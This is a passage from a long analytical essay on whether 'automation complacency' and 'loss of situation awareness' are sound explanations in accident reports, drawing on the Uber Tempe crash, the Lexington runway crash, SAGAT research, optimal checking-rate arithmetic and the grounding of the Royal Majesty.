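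Negligence is a legitimate judgement when a standard like this exists beforehand. The standard lets a court compare what someone did with what they knew they were supposed to do, without diagnosing their character. The judgement also doesn't depend on the outcome, since a driver who watches a show breaks the rule even if nobody crosses the road. An accident report that said "she looked at a phone, which the company had forbidden" would criticize Vasquez without presenting a label as a cause.

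The law also draws distinctions that "complacent" blurs. In Arizona, negligent homicide involves causing a death by failing to perceive a serious risk that a reasonable person would have perceived. Endangerment involves recklessness, or being aware of such a risk and disregarding it. Either could be described as complacency in an accident report. A prosecutor has to say which of the two she is alleging, although a plea bargain is a compromise and doesn't establish anyone's state of mind.

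A stated standard is weaker if nobody enforces it. Uber's drivers didn't sign its phone policy, which was part of a larger booklet, and they could have gathered from experience that the company seldom checked whether they followed it. This is a reason to share the blame, and perhaps to reduce the sentence, but the rule still applied.

It may also help explain why only the driver ended up in court. Clear rules covered what she could do with a phone, but hardly any covered how a company should test an automated car. Federal guidance was voluntary, and Arizona didn't require Uber to submit a safety plan for approval. Polk didn't say in her letter whether this influenced her. But if negligence depends on standards that exist in advance, operators will be easier to convict than companies wherever lawmakers have written rules only for operators. The Board recommended that Arizona require developers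 to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, which would reduce this imbalance.

### Does wording change the remedies?

Critics of the word "complacency" worry that it leads organisations to correct people when they should be changing equipment and working conditions. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) tested a broader version of this idea in *Accident Report Interpretation*. They gave each of 93 staff from construction companies one of three reports of the same real accident, in which a worker on a scaffold knocked a heavy tool off a bolt and it fell 16 metres without hurting anyone. Each participant then recommended three actions.

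One group read the original company report, which told a single story and focused on what the workers had done wrong. Another read an analysis of strengths and weaknesses in the way the company had organised the work. A third read personal accounts by the people involved. Recommendations that focused on individuals made up 27.55 percent of the total from readers of the original report, 8 percent from readers of the analysis, and 5.15 percent from readers of the personal accounts. Four recommendations called for punishment, including the "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew", and all four came from readers of the original report.

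The reports differed in their facts as well as their wording, so the experiment can't show what would happen if someone replaced a word and left the facts alone. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge that the two alternative reports, which Heraghty wrote for the experiment, included background information missing from the original. They argue that reporting style affects which facts a report includes, since an investigator who wants a single story leaves out whatever doesn't fit. That is a good reason to care about how investigators write reports.

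The numbers should be read with some caution too. More than half of the 27 recommendations about individuals from the first group were remarks such as "workers should have used the tool lanyards", which are complaints about the past rather than remedies. The statistical test appears to have counted every recommendation separately, although each person wrote roughly three, so the result is less certain than the reported probability of under 0.001 suggests. Even among readers of the original report, nearly three quarters of the recommendations concerned equipment, procedures or the organisation of the work.

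Other researchers have varied only the wording. In 2010 Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky had people read about a restaurant fire that began when a woman's napkin caught a candle. People who read that she had toppled the candle blamed her more, and thought she should pay more of the damages, than people who read that the candle had toppled. Results like this don't always hold up. Heraghty and colleagues cite a well-known finding that people favour tougher policing when a text calls crime a "beast" instead of a "virus", but Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect when they followed it up in 2014.

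None of these experiments tested the word "complacency". An experiment that did would give two groups of safety managers the same report on an operator who missed an alarm, with the same checking times, workload and display. The report would end "the operator was complacent" for one group and "the operator checked every 20 minutes" for the other. If both groups recommended the same changes, the critics would have to base their argument on what investigators leave out when they use the word.

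### Responsible for a machine

David Woods has long described a double bind in which designers give a machine the authority to act, while the organisation still holds the operator responsible for the result. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one consequence the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

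The Tempe case fits this description only in part. Vasquez had a working steering wheel and brake, and she would probably have had time to use them if she had been watching the road. She had no control over the conditions that made watching difficult, such as working alone on a loop she had driven dozens of times. Nor did she control Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the rest, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. A driver who had watched the road and still failed to recognise Herzberg in time would be a much clearer example of what Elish meant.

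Researchers took up the problem again in 2024, after Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argued that their field's idea of automation failure was too simple. In their commentary "Wrong, Strong, and Silent", Dekker and Woods discussed machines that act correctly for the situation represented in their software when the real situation is different. Uber's car did this for several seconds. It repeatedly classified Herzberg as a vehicle in the next lane, which a car can properly pass by driving straight on. No component had broken, and there was no fault light for a conscientious driver to notice. The driver could detect the failure only by watching the road herself and realising that the car wasn't slowing down.

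Uber made the driver's task easier when it resumed testing in December 2018. It put a second person back in each car, limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, and installed cameras that alert the driver and inform a supervisor when she looks away from the road for several seconds. These measures would help a driver whether people call her complacent, bored or distracted.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limitations, stop it and disregard its output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

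The duty falls primarily on the supplier, which is better than leaving it to the operator's conscience. But being aware of a tendency doesn't free anyone from it, and a company that had warned its operators about over-reliance could later use the warning against one of them. Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Uber had dropped a comparable safeguard five months before the crash.

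These requirements don't apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Cars come mostly under separate EU vehicle rules, so Article 14 would not directly govern a road test like the one in Tempe.

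## Is "loss of situation awareness" open to the same criticism?

Accident reports that blame a loss of situation awareness are often open to the same criticism as reports that blame complacency. Research on situation awareness is less open to it, because an experimenter can compare what an operator believes with the true state of the system before anything has gone wrong. The comparison also doesn't depend on how much the operator cared.

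### Stopping the simulation

Mica Endsley's definition of 1988 is still the most popular one. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, quote it and describe the three levels of awareness that she built on it. Suppose an autopilot stops holding 10,000 feet and the aircraft begins to sink by 200 feet a minute. A minute later, a fully aware pilot would have reached all three levels:

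- **Perception** of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space". He sees that the altimeter reads 9,800 feet.
- **Comprehension** of their meaning. He realises that the autopilot is no longer holding the altitude.
- **Projection** of "their status in the near future". He expects to be at 9,400 feet in two minutes unless he does something.

Endsley also devised the best-known test of awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the instruments and has a computer ask the pilot questions chosen at random from a prepared list. Suppose the simulation stops at 9,800 feet, and the computer asks for the altitude, whether the autopilot is holding it, and what it will be in two minutes. A pilot who answers "10,000 feet", "yes" and "10,000 feet" has lost track of his altitude. The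 experimenter can detect this by comparing his answers with the simulator's records, without waiting for a crash.

The score doesn't show whether the pilot was checking often enough. He might have looked at the altimeter a few seconds before the autopilot stopped holding altitude. A pilot who hardly ever looks could also get every answer right if he happened to glance at the panel just before the simulation stopped.

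Richard Pew, a psychologist at the research company BBN, liked the method partly because experimenters have to decide in advance which facts matter. In his paper in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), he pointed out that random questions give a good picture of awareness over a whole session but can't show what somebody knew at one critical moment. Accident investigators want to know what somebody knew at such a moment, but they can't stop a real flight to ask.

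Some other tests have the problem that SAGAT avoids. Pew describes an experiment in which a second aircraft seemed to be landing on a neighbouring runway, then turned towards the pilot's runway. The experimenters timed how long the pilot took to avoid it and used the delay as a measure of his awareness. This may be a good way to compare two displays, but if the delay is the only evidence that the pilot's awareness was poor, poor awareness can't also explain the delay.

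In a 2021 review, Endsley found that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in about 85 percent of 152 studies. That is encouraging, although researchers who found no difference may have been less likely to publish. People's ratings of their own awareness mostly didn't match their SAGAT scores, which isn't surprising, since people who miss a fact usually don't know they missed it.

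Blanking the instruments also makes the test partly one of memory. Stanton and colleagues point out that people who understand a situation well may have a simpler mental picture of it. An experienced pilot might not remember his exact altitude because he knows he can read it in half a second. He would score lower on SAGAT for this, even though he would have had no difficulty in flight.

### How much should an operator know?

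To score situation awareness, an experimenter needs a standard of what there was to know. Pew proposed two standards. The ideal is everything that experts, with time to think, would want the crew to know. The obtainable ideal is the part the crew could realistically have learned from well-designed equipment, given the limits of human attention. Pew wanted both standards set independently of what the crew did.

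Whether operators' awareness is compared with the ideal or with what was attainable can affect who seems to be at fault. The Miami controllers whose frozen radar display looked normal in 1976 fell far short of the ideal, but they may have known everything they could have learned from the display. Charles Billings, in his commentary on the 1995 conference, called a gap between the ideal and the attainable a design problem. If expert operators consistently knew less than they could have known, he blamed the presentation of the information or the training.

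Endsley had discussed the same choice after an earlier conference, whose proceedings were published as *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce). She recommended the ideal for evaluating equipment, because better sensors and displays change what is obtainable. She thought the obtainable ideal might be entirely appropriate for evaluating operators whose equipment stays the same. A court that followed her advice would ask what the operator could have known at the time.

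Hindsight can bias even the ideal, because Pew allowed experts to define it after the fact. Experts who know that an aircraft ran out of fuel will probably put the fuel gauge high on their list. Experimenters can avoid this by writing their questions before the session begins, but investigators start work only after they know what happened.

### From "ill-defined" to "cannot cause anything"

Nadine Sarter and David Woods were among the first critics, though they didn't want to abandon the concept. They called it "a critical but ill-defined phenomenon" in the title of their 1991 paper. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* quotes their complaint that the phrase had become "ubiquitous" while "a commonly accepted definition is still missing". They wanted researchers to stage complex, changing situations and find less intrusive ways to probe what pilots could recall and use.

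Their complaint about definitions was fair. Lloyd Hitchcock, who worked on air traffic control, told the 1993 conference that researchers had defined situation awareness as knowledge, as a skill and as a "sixth sense". Calling it a sixth sense only substitutes one label for another. Endsley's definition comes much closer to the decomposition that Dekker and Hollnagel asked for in 2004, because an experimenter can write a question for each level. "Comprehension" is still a broad word, but an experimenter can test it with a specific question such as "Is the autopilot holding your altitude?"

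Hitchcock also doubted that people who crash ever lack all awareness of their situation. He thought a wrong understanding of the situation caused far more problems than having none. "Loss" describes this poorly, because a crew that has mistaken one runway for another hasn't lost anything and may be quite sure where it is.

In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, John Flach (1995) accepted situation awareness as a description of a phenomenon but objected to using it as a cause. A description such as "Pilots often lose track of which mode the autopilot is in" prompts researchers to look for what in the display or the task makes this happen. "They chose the wrong mode because they had lost situation awareness" sounds as if the cause has already been found. Flach called this kind of explanation a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would be an obstacle to research.

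He also warned of circular reasoning in which "SA is presented as the cause of itself". An investigator reasons this way when they infer from a pilot's mistake that the pilot had lost awareness, and then use the lost awareness to explain the mistake.

Sidney Dekker has attributed a different version of this circular argument to Flach. In Dekker's version, which appears in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, you lost situation awareness because you were complacent, and we know you were complacent because you lost situation awareness. Flach's own summary of his article doesn't mention complacency, and the circle he describes there involves only one term. Dekker aimed his version at the model of complacency and attention that Parasuraman and Manzey published in 2010. He worded the exchange slightly differently in a 2016 editorial for HindSight, an air traffic safety magazine, so he seems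 to have been paraphrasing and extending Flach's point.

Dekker's version of the criticism is still fair for any report that infers complacency and loss of situation awareness from each other. But the reasoning isn't circular if there is separate evidence for either one. An experimenter could record how often people check an instrument and use SAGAT to test what they know about it. If people who rarely checked answered as well as everyone else, the claim that complacency leads to lost awareness would be wrong for that task.

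In the commentary he published after the 1995 conference, Billings wrote that "deficient situation awareness doesn't 'cause' anything". He suggested that diverted attention or too little time to acquire the data, for example, might cause an accident instead. His blunter remark, that constructs cannot cause anything, doesn't appear in that commentary or in the one he published after the 1993 conference, so he may only have said it aloud.

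The spoken version is too strong. A pilot who believes he is at 10,000 feet when he is at 2,000 has no reason to climb, and his belief can help cause a crash. If "lost situation awareness" is shorthand for that belief, it refers to a real cause, though vaguely. Billings's printed complaint is more convincing. He called the construct "too neat, too holistic and too seductive", and thought people found it too easy to cite the whole instead of the components that explain what happened.

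Accident investigators who treated loss of situation awareness as a cause were following researchers who already did so. Gilson and colleagues wrote in their foreword that it had resulted in the accident at Three Mile Island and the Eastern Airlines crash in the Everglades. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found a lack of situation awareness to be the leading causal factor.

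### What you knew then and what I know now

Dekker repeated his objection about hindsight in 2013. In 2015 he described loss of situation awareness as "the difference between what you knew then versus what I know now", and added that people turn this difference into a moral failing because they assume the operator should have known what they themselves know.

He illustrated the danger with an imaginary cross-examination. A lawyer cites a leading journal in a doctor's specialty to get the doctor to agree that accurate situation awareness is integral to optimal treatment. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that a particular combination of drugs had harmed this patient 18 years earlier in another state. The doctor didn't, and has no good answer when the lawyer reminds him of what he just agreed to.

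This is a good example of hindsight, since the old reaction stands out among thousands of facts in the patient's history only because she died. The doctor could use Pew's obtainable ideal to defend himself, by asking the lawyer how anybody treating the patient would have found the record. The lawyer's question is fair if the record was in the file on the doctor's desk, but if it was in a closed hospital's basement, he did nothing wrong by not knowing about it.

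Dekker's description doesn't fit a SAGAT score. If the simulation stops with the aircraft at 9,800 feet and the pilot says 10,000, his answer is compared with the true altitude at that moment, before anyone knows how the flight will end. After a real accident, hindsight often determines which gaps in a crew's knowledge people notice, but it doesn't create all of them.

The word "loss" implies a judgement, even without hindsight. If the plants in a hotel lobby die because nobody watered them, people blame the gardener and not the guests, because watering was the gardener's job. Similarly, a crew is unaware of countless facts during any flight, so an investigator who says that ignorance of one of them caused the crash is usually choosing something the crew was supposed to know. That judgement can be sound if an employer has told operators beforehand what they must keep track of. But it is still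 a judgement about duty, and an investigator who writes only "loss of situation awareness" hasn't defended it.

### Reports, a trial and an inquest

Dekker took his figure of 85 percent for the Australian reports of 1996 from a publication by the investigators, *Human Factors in Fatal Aircraft Accidents*. The title suggests that the count may cover only fatal accidents, which would make it a poor guide to all their reports from that year. A report can also mention lost awareness without calling it the cause, so the figure shows at most that the phrase was common.

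Dekker's other example is the Lexington crash of August 27, 2006. A regional jet was supposed to take off before dawn from runway 22, but its crew turned onto runway 26, which was unlit and about half as long, and the aircraft ran off the end. Dekker considered it circular for the investigators to explain the crash by a mixture of complacency and lost awareness.

The National Transportation Safety Board's formal statement of probable cause is more specific than this suggests, and doesn't mention complacency. The Board found that the crew did not use the available cues to identify where they were and did not check that they were on the correct runway. It listed their conversation about matters unrelated to the flight as a contributing factor, saying it "resulted in a loss of positional awareness". It also faulted the Federal Aviation Administration for not requiring controllers to give a specific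 clearance for each runway crossing.

"Positional awareness" is a narrower form of the term that Dekker objects to, but the Board's reasoning about the conversation isn't circular. The cockpit voice recorder captured the conversation, so the Board's evidence of a distraction didn't depend on the wrong turn. The conversation's contribution is less clear, because many crews presumably chat while taxiing and still find the right runway. The statement about unused cues explains less, since a crew that had used them properly would not have taken off from runway 26.

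The Lexington crash also shows that the gap in a crew's knowledge can exist before anyone has hindsight. The runway's painted number and the compass heading both showed at the time that the aircraft was in the wrong place, and the first officer remarked that it was strange to see no lights. An investigator can therefore say what the crew was mistaken about without relying on the crash, but would still have to explain why these cues didn't change their minds.

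Dekker's editorial in HindSight describes a case with much less evidence. Two US Navy fighters collided over the western Pacific in September 2014, and one pilot, Lieutenant Nathan Poloski, was never found. An admiral concluded that Poloski should have had more situation awareness, by which he meant looking outside as well as at his instruments. The Navy hadn't recovered either aircraft, and Poloski's aunt, a retired trial lawyer, told Dekker that it hadn't released the maintenance records. The editorial presents mainly the family's side, but it raises a good question about how anyone could know where Poloski was looking. The admiral's complaint was also about what Poloski should have checked, which is closer to complacency than to situation awareness as Endsley defines it.

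In the criminal case that Dekker mentions, Canadian prosecutors said that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in causing an accident that killed two people. He doesn't name the operator there, but the details fit the trial of Karl-Heinz Lilgert, the officer navigating the ferry *Queen of the North* when it missed a turn and struck an island in British Columbia in 2006. A jury convicted him in 2013 of criminal negligence causing death.

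Canadian law defines criminal negligence as showing "wanton or reckless disregard for the lives or safety of other persons". A gap between what Lilgert knew and what was true can't establish such disregard by itself, since a careful officer can also be mistaken. The prosecutors also had to argue that he had disregarded his duty to keep track of the ship. The case supports Dekker's worry that lawyers will use the field's vocabulary, but doesn't show that the jury would have acquitted Lilgert without it.

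The other legal case is an inquest into the deaths of three British soldiers, killed by an American bomb in Afghanistan in 2007. Dekker, relying on a newspaper report of April 2010, writes that the coroner found the aircrew had lost "situational awareness" and were looking at the wrong village. An English inquest establishes how people died and can't find anyone guilty. The detail about the village is far more useful than the phrase "situational awareness" because the next investigator can follow it up, for example by asking what coordinates the crew had received and whether anybody had asked them to describe what they saw.

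### Awareness outside the head

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) replied that her critics had misunderstood her model. Some had complained that it describes a fixed sequence of steps inside one person's head. She answered that the model includes a loop in which people gather more information by acting on their surroundings. She also pointed to the new displays, automated systems and training methods that research on situation awareness had helped to produce.

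This is a reasonable defence of the model as a guide for designers. If pilots answer more questions correctly with a new display, that is useful to know, whichever theory of the mind is right. The defence doesn't work for accident reports, because even a perfect model of awareness wouldn't give an investigator a record of what a dead pilot believed.

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker call their system-wide version of the concept "distributed situation awareness". Stanton and colleagues quote a definition of it as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". People may hold this knowledge in their heads, and devices may also capture it. *Is situation awareness all in the mind* contrasts this approach with one that places awareness only in people's minds and another that places it in the objects they use.

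Stanton and colleagues apply the idea to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In their account, the aircraft's systems were first unaware of its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then didn't know why it had disconnected or what they needed to do with the controls. An investigator who looked only at the pilots' awareness would miss the earlier problem in the aircraft's systems.

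Endsley objects that displays and computers aren't aware of anything. She seems right about the ordinary meaning of "aware", but this matters little here, because both sides can agree that the airspeed readings became unreliable and that the crew didn't understand what followed. The distributed approach is useful because it makes investigators trace how information passes between people and machines.

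Salmon and colleagues used it to study a 2007 collision near Kerang in Victoria, Australia, where a truck hit a passenger train at a level crossing and 11 passengers died. The truck driver had used the crossing about once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Prosecutors charged him with culpable driving, but a jury acquitted him. The researchers found that reports of earlier near misses hadn't reached everyone who needed them and that features of the site hid approaching trains. Authorities could act on these findings without deciding what was in the driver's mind.

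Concluding only that "the system lost awareness" would be no better than concluding that "the driver lost awareness". It might even be worse, since a system has no beliefs that researchers could test by pausing a simulation and asking questions. The account of Kerang is informative because it identifies the warnings that did not reach people.

### The two terms compared

| | Loss of situation awareness | Automation complacency |
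|---|---|---|
| What it attributes to the operator | Not knowing, or being wrong about, something in the situation | Checking too little, usually because of an attitude |
| What an observer compares it with | The true state of the system, and what the operator could have learned | A rate of checking that would have been sufficient |
| How to measure it before a failure | Stop a simulation and ask | Record the checks and compare them with a stated standard |
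| When a claim about one crew is circular | When the mistake is the only evidence | When the missed failure is the only evidence |
| Whether it implies blame | Only if the operator ought to have known | Usually, because it suggests that he didn't care enough |
| What remains to be explained | Why he didn't know | Why he checked so little |

The charge of circularity applies fully to "loss of situation awareness" in accident reports, because an investigator can infer lost awareness from a mistake as easily as complacency from a missed failure. The charge of overgeneralisation also applies, because people now use "situation awareness" to describe single pilots, surgical teams and entire transport systems, and a finding about one doesn't automatically hold for the others.

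The criticism that nobody can prove the claim false applies to "loss of situation awareness" only in such reports. A claim that a pilot in a simulator doesn't know his altitude is easy to test, because researchers can ask him, and a correct answer refutes it. It is harder to show that he checks his altitude too little, because even a perfect record of his eye movements wouldn't show how often he should have looked.

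The moral criticism applies less directly to "loss of situation awareness". Not knowing something isn't a vice, and a conscientious operator with a misleading display may know very little. People blame the operator by adding that he should have known, as the Canadian prosecutors apparently did. The word "complacent" usually includes criticism of the operator in its meaning.

Loss of situation awareness has its own weakness as an explanation, because it is so close to the mistake it is meant to explain. Frank Brenner of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL wrote in HindSight that blaming an accident on it is rather like saying that someone died of a heart attack. That diagnosis does rule out a stroke. Similarly, a finding that the Lexington crew didn't know which runway they were on rules out that they knowingly used the wrong one, but few people would have suspected that. A finding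 that they had stopped checking the runway number on routine departures would explain more, but there appears to be no record of those departures to check.

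## What would a mechanistic explanation have to specify?

A mechanistic explanation of why an operator missed a failure would have to specify what the operator could see, what determined where they looked, how they interpreted what they saw, and how often they should have looked. It would also have to imply that a specific change, such as a louder alarm or a second person, would have led to a different result.

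The best-known account of mechanisms is "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), by the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is how one nerve cell signals to another. An electrical impulse reaches the end of the first cell and makes it release a chemical, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the second cell, changing its voltage. Each step brings about the next, so anyone who knows the mechanism can work out how to interrupt it, for example with a drug that blocks the receptors.

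Machamer, Darden and Craver called an account with missing steps a sketch. A sketch can be useful as long as people know where the gaps are. Craver later warned against "filler terms", words such as "process" and "represent" that cover a gap without filling it. Investigators often use "complacency" this way, to cover the gap between a machine's years of reliability and the failure the operator missed.

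On this account, a mechanistic explanation stops at the parts that scientists in the field treat as basic, so an explanation of a missed failure doesn't have to go down to nerve cells. For someone who designs ships' bridges, a look, a reading and an alarm may be basic enough.

### From a late response to a mechanism

An explanation of why the ship's engineer noticed at 2:20 that his cooling pump had failed at 2:05 has to start with his behaviour, in units that someone can count. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) treats monitoring as a series of samples. It distinguishes overt sampling, in which a person's eyes visibly move between sources of information, from covert sampling, in which the person switches attention between sources in the same place. An eye tracker can count only overt samples, so an explanation that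 depends on which of two numbers on the same screen the engineer was reading needs other evidence.

The explanation also needs a minute-by-minute record of what the display showed. Suppose the temperature normally wanders by two degrees, and it rose by only one degree in the first ten minutes after the pump failed. The engineer would then have seen nothing unusual at 2:10, and the real delay was closer to five minutes than to fifteen.

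The explanation would also have to specify what other work he was doing and what would have happened if he had left it. Stopping a leak that is spraying seawater over a switchboard is a better reason to stay away from the display than finishing a crossword. Checking the display also takes some effort, even when nothing is happening.

A mechanistic explanation must also specify what determines when the operator looks, which is the hardest part. Senders and colleagues noticed that in one prominent model, attention was both the channel that carries information and the system that directs the channel. The directing system then seems to need an attention of its own. They described this as an appeal to a hierarchy of "homunculi", or little people inside the head, and thought it cast doubt on all such models. A "complacent attitude" is also a homunculus if it is supposed to decide that a gauge doesn't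 need checking.

A theory can avoid the homunculus by stating a rule for when a person looks. Senders and colleagues proposed that the time until the next look depends on the last value the person read, so an engineer who finds the temperature close to its limit will look again sooner. For automation, the rule also has to specify how experience with a reliable machine changes the time between looks.

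Several rules could produce the same fifteen-minute delay. The engineer may have been busy with the leak, years of normal readings may have taught him to look less often, or he may have walked a fixed round that ended at the display. If he was busy, he should check the display more often once someone else takes over the leak. If he had learned from normal readings, relieving him of the leak should make little difference, but a pump failure the week before should have made him check more. Changing the order of the round should matter only if he was following one. An explanation that fits the delay but implies nothing about these changes gives the ship's owner no reason to choose one remedy over another.

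### Four ways to miss a failure

"He was complacent" can describe an operator who didn't look, but people also say it about operators who looked but didn't detect the failure, detected it but didn't understand it, or understood it but didn't act. The table applies these four possibilities to the engineer and lists the data that would distinguish them.

| What went wrong | What the engineer did | Data that would show it |
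|---|---|---|
| Not looking | He didn't open the temperature display between 2:05 and 2:20 | Eye movements, or a log of the pages he opened |
| Looking without detecting | He opened it at 2:12 but didn't notice that the reading was high | A recorded look after the change, and a wrong answer when someone asks for the reading |
| Detecting without understanding | He noticed the reading and blamed a faulty sensor | What he said at the time, or whether he tested the sensor |
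| Understanding without acting | He realised that the pump had failed but finished repairing the leak first | A correct remark or log entry, followed by a delay before he touched the controls |

An alarm would help an engineer who wasn't looking, but not one who already knew about the pump and was waiting for permission to stop the engine. Counting how often someone looks at a gauge isn't enough to explain a missed failure, because Duley found that people miss failures on gauges in their line of sight. Counting the failures someone reports isn't enough either, because an engineer may notice a slight rise and wait for stronger evidence, which reflects his response criterion rather than his eyesight. Experimenters can tell the difference by also counting false alarms. Someone who has become more cautious will report fewer real failures and raise fewer false alarms, whereas someone who can no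 longer tell the two apart will report fewer real failures without a drop in false alarms.

People can also fail to act for reasons that have nothing to do with monitoring. *Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents a model of why people were so unprepared for the global financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the model, people can process only a limited amount of information when they plan for different contingencies, so they are unprepared for an event if it is improbable and the best response to it is unrelated to what they normally do. (The model also requires that each person's best action depends on what others do, which may not apply to a man alone in an engine room.) An engineer could therefore see at once that the pump had failed and still lose ten minutes because he had never thought through the steps for restarting it, which checking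 the pump more often wouldn't have taught him.

### How often is often enough?

Moray and Inagaki argue that only an operator who checks less often than the best rate can be called complacent. A missed signal alone isn't evidence of complacency, because even an operator who checks at the best rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a signal appears. Aerossurance quotes them as adding that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

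In "Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour" (2003), Moray added names for the alternatives to complacency. A sceptical operator checks too often, and a eutactic one, from the Greek for "well ordered", checks at about the right rate. A term for checking too often is useful because an operator who keeps staring at a reliable gauge is neglecting something else.

The following example is invented, with numbers that make the arithmetic easy. An engineer checks a pump every *T* hours. Each check costs *c*, in lost work. The pump fails *r* times an hour on average, and each failure costs *d* for every hour that nobody notices it. If a check always reveals a failure, the average delay is *T*/2 hours, so

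cost per hour = *c*/*T* + *r*·*d*·*T*/2

Checking more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens when *T* is the square root of 2*c*/(*r*·*d*). If *c* is 1 and *d* is 400, the best interval is half an hour for a pump that fails once in 50 hours (*r* = 0.02) and an hour for one that fails once in 200 hours (*r* = 0.005).

| | Pump fails once in 50 hours | Pump fails once in 200 hours |
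|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour, checking every 30 minutes | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cost per hour, checking every 60 minutes | 5 | 2 |

An engineer who checks the pump hourly checks too seldom on the ship with the worse pump and exactly often enough on the ship with the better one, even though his logs on the two ships could be identical. On the ship with the better pump, a failure will still go unnoticed for half an hour on average, and for more than 45 minutes one time in four. If one of those failures ruins an engine, an investigator will find that nobody had looked at the pump for most of an hour.

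The same arithmetic applies to an engineer who is learning how reliable a pump is. Suppose he starts with an estimate of one failure in 50 hours and gives it as much weight as 50 hours of experience. After 150 hours without a failure, his estimate should be one failure in 200 hours, and his best interval between checks doubles from 30 minutes to 60. A rational operator will therefore check a machine less as it proves reliable, so a decline in checking isn't enough to show complacency. But the decline should be slow, because the best interval grows with the square root of experience. He would need another 600 hours without a failure to justify checking only every two hours. If he doubled the interval after every quiet week, he would soon be trusting the pump more than the evidence justified.

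The benchmark also depends on the job. If the engineer is repairing a leak and each check is four times as burdensome, hourly checks become best even for the worse pump. If an unclear display means he recognises a failure only half the times he looks, the average delay rises from *T*/2 to 3*T*/2, and his best interval for the worse pump falls from 30 minutes to about 17. Even if he checks that often, he will take 26 minutes on average to notice a failure, compared with 15 minutes with a clear display. A shipowner who buys the unclear display therefore gives him more work and makes him slower to notice failures, however conscientious he is.

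Critics doubt that anyone can find the best checking rate for real work. SKYbrary's entry describes the optimum as very difficult to define rigorously, and then calls under-sampling impossible to establish because nobody can define the optimum. It is hard to define, but a rough estimate is enough to judge clear cases. In the invented example, an interval *k* times the best one multiplies the cost by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2. An interval that is 50 percent too long adds only about 8 percent to the cost, while one that is four times too long more than doubles it. Nobody should call an engineer complacent for an interval 50 percent too long, but one who checks every four hours when he should check every hour is checking too little, even if the estimates are somewhat wrong.

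The more serious problem is choosing the numbers. A passenger would probably give more weight to an undetected failure than a shipping company would. The failure rate must be one the engineer could reasonably have estimated at the time, since a rate that investigators calculate after the accident would reintroduce hindsight. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily, so it would be wrong for an engine that seizes after twenty minutes. Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* presents a benchmark of this kind for a simulated flight task, where the experimenters control these quantities.

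A benchmark describes what an operator should do, but a mechanistic explanation has to specify the process that leads him to look. Two engineers may both check the display every half hour, one because it is next to the kettle and the other because he has worked out the risk.

### The *Royal Majesty*

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Its officers thought they were about 17 miles away. No one was killed or injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), is detailed enough to show how many of these requirements an investigator can meet after a real accident.

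The Board could explain almost completely what the equipment did. The cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated within about an hour of departure. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the makers of the autopilot hadn't programmed it to read that mark. The autopilot also calculated its own dead-reckoning position and would have sounded a loud alarm if that had differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But both calculations used the same speed and heading, so they agreed, and the alarm didn't sound while the wind and sea pushed the ship off its track by about half a mile an hour.

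The Board also established what the officers could have seen and heard. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch for one second when it lost the satellites. For the rest of the voyage it displayed "SOL" and "DR", codes for an invalid position and dead reckoning, in characters much smaller than those around them. Its three-inch-high screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The map on the console showed the ship on its intended track. Whoever installed the system had left the receiver's external alarm unconnected.

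Two fishing boats noticed the ship in the wrong place that evening and tried to call it by radio. When nobody answered, one fisherman suggested to the other, in Portuguese, "Maybe nobody on the bridge is paying attention." The officers were in fact plotting the ship's position every hour, as the master required. They used the GPS receiver for these positions and for their speed record, which had hourly entries from 3 p.m. on June 9 until 10 p.m. on June 10. If an officer read the screen for each entry, they looked at it 32 times while it was displaying the codes.

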